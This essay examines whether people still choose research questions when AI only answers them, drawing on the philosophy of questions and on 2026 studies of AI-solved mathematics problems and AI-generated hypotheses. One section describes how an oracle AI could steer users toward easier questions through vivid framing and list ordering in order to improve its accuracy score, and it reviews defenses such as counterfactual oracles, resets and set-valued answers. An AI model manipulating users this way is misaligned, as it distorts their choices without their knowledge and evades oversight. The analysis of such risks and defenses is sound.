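Suppose that every Monday the biologist types "What should I ask next?", copies the top suggestion into the query box and runs whatever experiment it calls for. She sincerely wants the answers. The division is formally intact, since she submits every query and the machine only replies, but she hasn't chosen any of the questions.

The biologist might object that she chose to follow the advice, much as a diner chooses when she tells the waiter to bring whatever is good. That is a real choice, but it is only one, not fifty. Letting someone else choose also works for the diner because she will notice if the food is bad. The biologist may not notice a bad question, because its answer can still be accurate.

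A person who really chooses among suggested questions seems to need the ability to judge the suggestions, reject them and add her own.

To judge a question an AI suggests, a researcher has to understand it and have some idea of what the answer would be good for. How often she accepts suggestions is weak evidence of whether she is judging them, because an expert might accept fifty in a row if all fifty were good. A better test would be for her laboratory to mix ten deliberately poor questions in with forty good ones and see which she rejects. Accepting all fifty would show that she isn't judging them, while rejecting nine of the poor ones and only two of the good ones would show that she is.

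Her right to reject suggestions also has to be practical to use. If an automated laboratory costs $5,000 a day to run and sits idle until she approves something, or if her director demands a written explanation whenever she departs from the top suggestion, she will seldom use it.

If she can't add questions, she can only veto them, which gives her little control over a list that somebody or something else writes. Suppose she would value a project on gene D at 100, a new variation on gene A at 60 and her current project at 50. If the list contains only variations on gene A, she will sensibly accept one. She will never have approved anything she disliked, but she will end up with a project she values much less than the one on gene D.

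Somebody has to meet these conditions, but it need not be the person who submits the query. Many doctoral students work on questions that they couldn't have thought of or properly judged, but their supervisors usually made a real choice. If the supervisor also took the question from the top of the machine's list, then nobody made that choice.

The conditions may also be too weak. A young biologist who has learned what makes a good question entirely from the system's suggestions could judge, reject and add questions, but always by the system's standards. Students have always learned their standards from teachers, but most have had several teachers who disagreed with one another.

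People may also have these abilities and not use them. In a preregistered experiment, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared how people used an AI with how they used what they believed was a human. They sent the AI more messages that treated it as an oracle, a kind of use the paper studies for subjective personal questions. Participants who described AI more warmly and positively sent more of these messages. The experiment wasn't about research, and scientists may be more careful at work. But if people defer to a machine about their own lives, they probably sometimes defer to it about what to study.

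### When nobody can list the answers

The biologist can add gene D to the list only if she has thought of it. *Group Inquiry* uses the term "deep ignorance" for not knowing the possible answers to a question, as opposed to not knowing which of them is right. For example, physicists can look for the correct fundamental theory before they know what kind of thing it would be.

Someone in this state faces an option question: what are the possible answers? Each answer to it is a way of sorting all the possibilities into cells, and even a small case offers many. Three genes, each active or inactive, have eight combinations, which can be sorted in 4,140 ways. One way corresponds to the question "Is gene A active?" and another to "Are exactly two of the genes active?" Most of the other questions are pointless, and none involves a fourth gene.

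The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger distinguished two ways of being stuck on a question, and *On Knowing What One Does Not Know* (Wilholt, 2020) applies the distinction to scientific research. A person is in a "p-predicament" if she thinks a question has a right answer but sees decisive objections to every answer she can think of. She is in a "b-predicament" if the question has a right answer that she cannot conceive of.

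Bromberger's example of a p-predicament is a prison whose guards discover an escape tunnel and can't imagine how the prisoner got rid of the dirt. Guards at another prison know that an escaped prisoner must have used either the moat or the garden. They don't know which, but they aren't in a p-predicament.

People can be in a b-predicament without realizing it. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried to explain why Mercury's orbit rotates faster than predicted. He thought an undiscovered planet might be pulling on it. He had a plausible answer, so he wasn't in a p-predicament. But the right answer depended on general relativity, which Einstein didn't complete until 1915, and nobody in Le Verrier's time could have thought of it.

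Le Verrier could at least state his question. Wilholt also imagines a follower of Aristotle's physics, who believes that heavenly bodies move in circles forever by their nature. The question "What force keeps the planets on their paths?" would make no sense to him, just as it makes no sense to a modern physicist to ask what force keeps a baseball moving after it leaves the pitcher's hand. Arguably he lacks the concept of force that the question requires. He could put every question he was able to formulate to an answer-only system and never ask this one.

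Wilholt thinks new concepts often come from questions that people can already ask. Physicists before Einstein could understand the question of when two distant events are simultaneous. By taking it seriously, Einstein ran into problems that led him to revise the concepts it relied on, and the revised concepts let physicists ask questions they couldn't have asked before. On this view, the person who discovers a new question has often struggled with an old one. If she has the machine work on the old question instead, she may never run into the problems that would lead her to the new one.

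### Could the system supply the concept?

An answer-only system could help by showing people that they may not have thought of the right explanation. Suppose Le Verrier had a Predictor trained on the astronomy of his day and asked it about four explanations: an undiscovered planet, a ring of small bodies, a slight flattening of the Sun and faulty measurements. If the Predictor gave them 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent, and no two could be true together, that would leave a 75 percent chance that the explanation was something he hadn't considered. He still couldn't think of the right answer, but he would know that it probably wasn't on his list.

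Wilholt calls this kind of gain "Socratic progress." In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to double the area of a square, and the boy becomes willing to look for the right method only after he realizes that his first idea fails. The Predictor can help in this way only if it reserves some probability for theories that nobody has named. The ideal posterior does so because it averages over all available theories, but a real network trained on the writings of confident astronomers might reproduce their confidence.

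Getting from there to the concept of curved spacetime is harder, because the Predictor assesses statements and Le Verrier can't write one about it. Varzi's list has a similar problem because its vocabulary is fixed in advance. A truth that needs a new word can appear on the list only if the old words can paraphrase it within the length limit. Mathematicians of Le Verrier's time had already begun to describe curved spaces, so perhaps somebody could have written a suitable paraphrase. But there are so many possible statements that something would have had to search for it.

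A generator could carry out that search. It might coin a term, define it and write statements that use it. The Predictor could then estimate how well the statements account for Mercury's orbit. If they did much better than the alternatives, people would have good reason to learn the term. Nothing in the philosophy of questions rules this out. A complete system could supply a new concept, but the concept would come from the generator rather than the Predictor, which only answers questions.

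The resulting question could still become a person's own. On Wilholt's account, to be aware that they don't know the answer to a question, people must understand a formulation of it and accept that it has a correct answer, but the formulation can be someone else's. A biologist who learns a new concept from a machine can meet both conditions, just as she could if she learned it from a colleague.

The ability to reject suggestions can lead people to discard good questions. If a machine suggested "What force keeps the planets on their paths?", the Aristotelian would dismiss the question as confused, which would be reasonable given his other beliefs. To take it seriously, he would have to doubt his belief that circular motion in the heavens needs no cause. An answer-only system could give him grounds for doubt, but only if he asked about that belief. A laboratory could therefore require that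 before researchers discard a suggested question as senseless, they ask the system about the belief that makes it seem senseless.

### Steering her toward easy questions

A suggestion can also serve a purpose other than the user's. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warns that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. If developers score an oracle on its accuracy, it might use its answers to steer users toward easier questions, which would raise its score without making it better at answering.

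Suppose a system is typically 99 percent sure of its answers about gene A and 60 percent sure of its answers about gene D, and is right as often as those figures imply. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it loses about 0.08 bits on each question about gene A and 0.97 bits on each question about gene D. If the biologist asks fifty of each, the total loss is about 53 bits. If she asks ninety about gene A and ten about gene D, the total falls by two-thirds, to about 17 bits, although the system is no more accurate about either gene.

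The system could bring this about without lying, by explaining its answers about gene A more vividly or by putting suggestions about gene D at the bottom of the list. A guardrail that screens for harmful messages would probably find none.

Earlier work on oracles offers several defenses. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information, and a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists another defense, resetting the oracle after each question so that it can't manipulate a user over a long series of answers.

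Limiting how much the AI can say and resetting its memory only partly protect people from being steered. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 1,024 questions. And resets don't stop a system with a constant bias toward easy questions, because it can push in the same direction every time without remembering earlier sessions.

The counterfactual oracle does better because it answers as if no one will read the answer, so it has no incentive to influence a reader. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that anyone who reads the answer knows this assumption is false. If the biologist asks which question her laboratory will find most fruitful, the answer will describe a laboratory that never received any advice.

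Scientist AI's designers try to prevent any incentive to steer users toward easier questions. Under consequence-invariant training, nothing a user does after reading an answer can affect how the developers score the Predictor, so it gets no credit if users then ask easier questions. This is a good reply to the worry about easy questions, which arises only if the score can improve when users change what they ask.

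This reply is weaker against the broader worry about influence, because a system can steer people without any incentive to do so. If the data cover gene A thoroughly and gene D thinly, the Predictor's answers about gene A will be more definite. A biologist who likes definite answers may drift toward studying gene A even if nothing in the system favors it. The reply also applies only to the Predictor, and a separate model or program would probably write the suggestions.

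### Answering with a set

Heitzig addresses a different kind of freedom, which an oracle has when giving any of several answers would make that answer true. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10 percent, they hold back and the chance becomes 10 percent. If it says 90 percent, the company attracts money and effort and the chance becomes 90 percent. Either answer would be accurate, so the oracle can't use accuracy to choose between them, and its choice decides the company's future.

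His solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Let C be the set it reports, and let f(C) be the probability of success if it reports C. Heitzig requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any part of the answer that a reader might act on, and it can be empty, which stands for getting no answer. The equation requires that whichever part she acts on, the resulting probability lies within the reported set, and that every probability in the set can result this way. Several sets may satisfy the equation, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest one, which the oracle has to report.

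Under some simplifying assumptions, the answer is a range that is easy to calculate. Suppose the startup would have a 40 percent chance if the oracle gave no answer. In Heitzig's example, announcing 40 percent would lower the chance to 31 percent, announcing 31 percent would lower it to about 23, and so on down to 10 percent, where it stays. The oracle reports "between 10 and 40 percent." It leaves out 90 percent, which is also self-fulfilling, because a reader who starts from 40 would never reach it. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives a range of 10 to 90 percent.

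The method could help with forecasts about research itself. Suppose a funding agency asks whether gene A will be the main focus of work on the disease in five years. Laboratories tend to work on what gets funded, so if the agency funds according to the forecast, either a high or a low forecast might come true. An oracle free to choose between them would be choosing which questions the field studies. Having it report a set of forecasts instead takes that choice away.

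Heitzig proves that the set shrinks to a single number when announcing an answer has no effect on the event in question, as with ordinary scientific queries. Whether gene A drives the disease doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, so the biologist would still read "70 percent." That figure could lead her to ask about gene A next instead of gene D. Heitzig doesn't try to prevent this, because he thinks people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn. His proposal therefore addresses the steering of later questions only when the query is a forecast that could come true by being announced.

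Designers could apply his idea to the questions a program suggests. Each of several questions might prove the most fruitful if the laboratory took it up, because the laboratory would then give it staff and equipment. In that case, the program could show all of them without choosing among them. It would have to list them in some order, and people tend to start at the top, but the order could be random.

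A biologist who judges, rejects and adds questions could still be steered gradually toward easy ones, even if each of her choices is sensible. To check for this, her laboratory could have half its teams, chosen at random, write down their own questions for the month before seeing any suggestions. After a year, it could compare how many questions from each half the system had already been able to answer with confidence. A large difference would show how far the suggestions had moved the teams, but not whether anything in the system was trying to steer them.

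## What happens when people set the problems and AI solves them?

Nobody has finished building an answer-only system, so its effect on research is still a matter of argument. But in 2026 people gave thousands of research problems to other kinds of AI, mostly agents. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes agents that go far beyond answering queries by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and discovering algorithms. The record of these systems shows how asking and answering are separated in practice, but not how well an answer-only system would perform.

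### A year of answers in mathematics

The split is easiest to see in mathematics, because people can often state a problem in a sentence or two and a computer can check the solution. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the problems solved in 2026 was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models.

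OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372 of them, including full solutions to 63 percent and special cases of another 27 percent. thezvi (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average.

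A ranking like djbinder's can include only problems that somebody has already posed. In February, the historian Dan Cohen noted in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* (Cohen, 2026) that people had developed the problems AI was solving, and that a surprising number came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He likened this work to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the solving of puzzles within an existing framework. AI's results since then are far more impressive, but the most famous still answers a question that Bernhard Riemann raised in the mid-nineteenth century.

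Cohen's example of a different kind of question is "How long is the coast of Britain?", the title of a 1967 paper by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. The coast has no single length, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and gives a larger total. Mandelbrot's attempt to make sense of this led to fractal geometry. A system that treated the question as something to look up and returned a number of kilometers would have missed what was interesting about it. Cohen thinks an AI trained only on writings from before Mandelbrot's paper would not have been curious about the coast. That is a guess, though a plausible one for a system that waits for queries.

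### Who chose the problem, the steps and the verdict

The roles were fairly clear when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of Erdős's problems. Erdős posed the problems, some of them more than half a century ago. The mathematician Thomas Bloom curates a list of them, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he had to work out the most sensible version of those Erdős stated unclearly. DeepMind chose 353 open problems to try.

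The agents then took over. In the most elaborate version, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, they worked from a shared collection of proof sketches, which other agents scored for plausibility and novelty and then ranked. Lean checked each step, and its error messages fed into the next attempt. People returned only at the end, to check the results. A much simpler version, in which a language model kept correcting its work against Lean, could also prove all nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

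So people chose the problems and made the final judgment on the answers, while the agents directed the search. This has little downside if the only goal is a correct proof, since Lean will reject an incorrect one however the agents came up with it. A biologist would have more to lose, because the steps of her search are experiments, and those that lead nowhere use up money, animals and time.

People can also take part while AI works on a problem. A mathematician might, for example, guide a team of agents as they look for a proof. She directs the search much more if she proposes the strategy than if she picks the most promising of ten finished arguments.

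AI can also supply the strategy. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes a paper for which DeepMind's system Aletheia provided the overall plan of a proof and human mathematicians worked out the details. The proposed division of inquiry would instead leave the planning to people.

Choosing the problem sometimes took no expertise. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, a Ukrainian news report, says that an Anthropic employee without special mathematical training asked a model to try to prove a hypothesis more than 150 years old. The model coordinated the work itself for a day and a half, using 60 subagents and trying 650 ideas. Two of the company's mathematicians then confirmed the results. The employee could choose well because generations of mathematicians had already established that the problem was worth solving.

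In another case, one person picked the problem and another submitted it to the AI. *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026), an article on the Polish site GeekWeek, reports that the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio named two open problems in group theory in a YouTube interview. A few days later, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, obtained with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fournier-Facio knew why the problem mattered, and the student only had to pass it on to the model. Crediting the question to whoever typed the query would mean crediting the student instead of Fournier-Facio.

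Companies also had their own reasons for choosing problems. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on them only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", as TechRadar reports in *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* This is only partly true of the October release. Mathematicians had asked the questions, often in print, but a company decided which ones to answer and when.

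### Proving the wrong thing

Someone also has to translate each problem into a form that Lean can check, and a small slip can change the question. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a volunteer forgets "greater than 2", a machine can refute the statement in one line, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the refutation, even though it tells us nothing about the actual conjecture.

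People already lend their AI agents to open problems through Left to Solve, a website that a student in France opened in late November. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days. But Tom's Guide, in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, found that the site's records include valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, which the site puts in a separate category. OpenAI's October release required similar checking. Fewer than half of its results had complete Lean proofs, and Leech and colleagues pointed out four days later that people still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems.

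The checking is a modern version of Bloom's work on Erdős's list. The checker must know what the problem was for, which may not be clear from the text alone. An AI could help by listing odd consequences of a formal statement, such as that it fails for the number 2. Someone would then have to judge whether the formal statement misrepresents the conjecture or the conjecture itself is false.

### What the answers did to the questions

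Mathematicians value problems partly for what people find while working on them. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about how fluids flow, 28 Fields medalists published a letter of protest, which more than 8,000 colleagues have signed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) summarizes their complaint that AI companies, by using open problems to test their models, risk closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

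One of the year's first big results suggests that this needn't happen. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted its main technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture.

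Whether this happens seems to depend on how much of the reasoning people can follow. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, recounts how the mathematician Geordie Williamson compared two of Alpöge's results. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem the wrong way, and they soon understood it. A month later he made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, or about 250,000 pages. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to get through it, and hundreds or perhaps thousands of experts are trying to understand it.

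A system like Scientist AI might help mathematicians less than these agents did if it returned only a probability. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they would have learned almost nothing from a figure of 99 percent. They wanted a proof, ideally one with ideas they could use elsewhere. The Explainer's statements might supply some of those ideas, but its designers intend them mainly to make the estimate more accurate.

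Fast answers may also make people less willing to share their questions. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers, for fear that bots will collect them and solve them first. Doctoral students looking for a problem can no longer find one there. Having people ask and AI answer works less well if people have a reason to keep their best questions to themselves.

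### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Outside mathematics, a good idea usually has to wait for an experiment. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

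Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI.

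The backlog may be growing because scientists have more good ideas than their laboratories can handle, in which case they need more equipment and staff. It may also be growing because they are storing up ideas that were never worth testing, and better judgment about what to ask would help more. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Codreanu says in an interview, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), that his team didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

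On either explanation, choosing becomes more important. Suppose the biologist's laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year. If her group thinks of twelve, she only has to drop the two weakest. If AI raises the number to a hundred, she has to reject ninety, and which ten she keeps will depend heavily on how she ranks them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives the example of Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

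Codreanu expects AI to help with this too, for example by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how much each counts. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of an easy test of a minor idea and an expensive test of an important one, much as changing the measure of value can reorder a designer's ranking of experiments.

People may also lack the time to choose. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) followed three teams that used AI in a short research project. All three complained that it produced material faster than they could take it in. One wrote mid-session that there was "no time to consume AI generated results and make knowledgeable decisions on it." The teams logged 33 interactions, marking one as accepted, five as modified and none as rejected. They recorded no decision for the other 27, though they may have evaluated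 some of these without writing it down. But two of the teams cut back on AI or switched it off at important moments, which suggests that the shortage of time was a real problem for them.

### Are the machine's ideas as good?

In early experiments, people rated ideas before anyone tried them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing. Some wrote ideas, and some reviewed those ideas and a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' and perhaps slightly less feasible.

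In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 others carry out ideas assigned to them at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper about it. When other researchers reviewed the papers, scores for the model's ideas had fallen further than scores for the human ones on every measure, and the model's lead had disappeared. Both studies used a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how good AI's ideas are now. They still give reason for caution about judging ideas before anyone has carried them out, as a biologist must when picking from a list of suggestions.

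In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), AI proposed hypotheses about the puzzle behind each scientist's published paper, based on the paper's content. The 6,749 scientists who took part then rated a mixture of these and their own hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. The AI's hypotheses tended to resemble one another and left out null hypotheses, under which the supposed effect doesn't exist.

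That omission could mislead the biologist badly. If she asked such a system how gene A causes the disease, it might offer six mechanisms and never suggest that gene A has nothing to do with it. An answer-only system would have less of this problem if she thought to ask it how likely it is that gene A plays no part. But she is least likely to think of asking when every suggestion in front of her assumes that gene A is involved.

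Other tests in 2026 looked at how well AI explains observations that researchers give it. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), the best agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. On the benchmark's measure of accuracy, its explanations scored 22.7 points below the reference explanations on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared how well 25 AI models, 13 professors and 60 doctoral students could predict patterns in racial and gender inequality, explain them, and revise their explanations in light of new evidence. Neither the models nor the people were better at everything.

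In all of these experiments, people chose the subject beforehand. The 6,749 scientists had already found the puzzles, and the researchers who compared theories had chosen inequality as the topic. So the results concern possible answers, which Habgood-Coote would class under the option question. They don't show whether a machine can find a puzzle worth solving.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT in everyday use. Scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

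This is nearly the reverse of what supporters of the division might hope for. People word the particular questions, while the AI suggests general directions, and such a suggestion can affect years of work. But the messages don't show what the scientists did with the proposals. Someone may ask for twenty directions and pursue none of them, or use the list to see what others are likely to be doing and avoid it. The scientists had also signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

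### Fewer topics?

If many scientists take their directions from similar systems, they may end up studying the same things. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warns in UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas* that AI could concentrate research on popular topics. The main evidence on this comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026.

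Hao and colleagues studied 41 million papers from the natural sciences. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, they found that scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the collective range of topics shrank by nearly 5 percent, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent. Hao and colleagues describe AI-assisted work as moving toward the areas with the most data.

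The figures could also arise without AI narrowing what scientists study. Suppose ten genes might be involved in a disease and large datasets exist for only two of them. AI tools need large datasets, so the scientists who use AI will mostly be those who already study these two genes. AI users would then cover fewer genes than their colleagues, even if the tools had never changed anyone's choice of topic.

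The narrowing may also have an older cause. A neuroscientist writing in Persuasion blames the way institutions reward scientists. Only about 10 percent of grant applications succeed, and universities count papers and citations when they decide whom to keep, so researchers choose safe projects that will reliably yield publications. On this account, AI adds to the problem by making it easier to do what institutions already reward. If so, a laboratory could change its tools and see little improvement unless its funders changed their rules.

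The study's age also limits what it shows about asking a machine for questions. Its first version dates from December 2024, before today's research agents. Many of the tools in use until then were specialized programs for analyzing data, and a scientist who used one to classify images of cells wasn't asking it what to study.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* adds a comparison over time, reporting that the range of ideas in 39 million papers narrowed after ChatGPT appeared. This avoids comparing AI enthusiasts with everyone else, but other things changed in the same years, including research budgets and the lingering effects of the pandemic.

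Scientists' own reports are mixed. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most said AI had broadened their research agendas and given them more access to insights from other fields. About half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both may be true of the same scientist, who could read more widely than before and still pick a project whose data are ready. These reports are some evidence that AI itself has an effect, since the scientists were describing a change in their own choices, though people aren't always right about why they chose something.

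Some narrowing is therefore likely, but nobody knows how much of it AI has caused. A company that offers scientists free access to its models could help find out by choosing recipients at random from the applicants, then comparing the topics that recipients and the other applicants publish on over the next few years.

Designers could also build tools that lead people to new questions. Kuhn thought that new questions come from repeated encounters with anomalies, observations that don't fit existing theories. Cohen suggests that AI could show people more anomalies, or scan the literature on a subject and report what nobody has studied. An answer-only system could do part of this if someone asked. The biologist might learn that ninety papers had tested gene A and only two had tested gene D, and want to know why.
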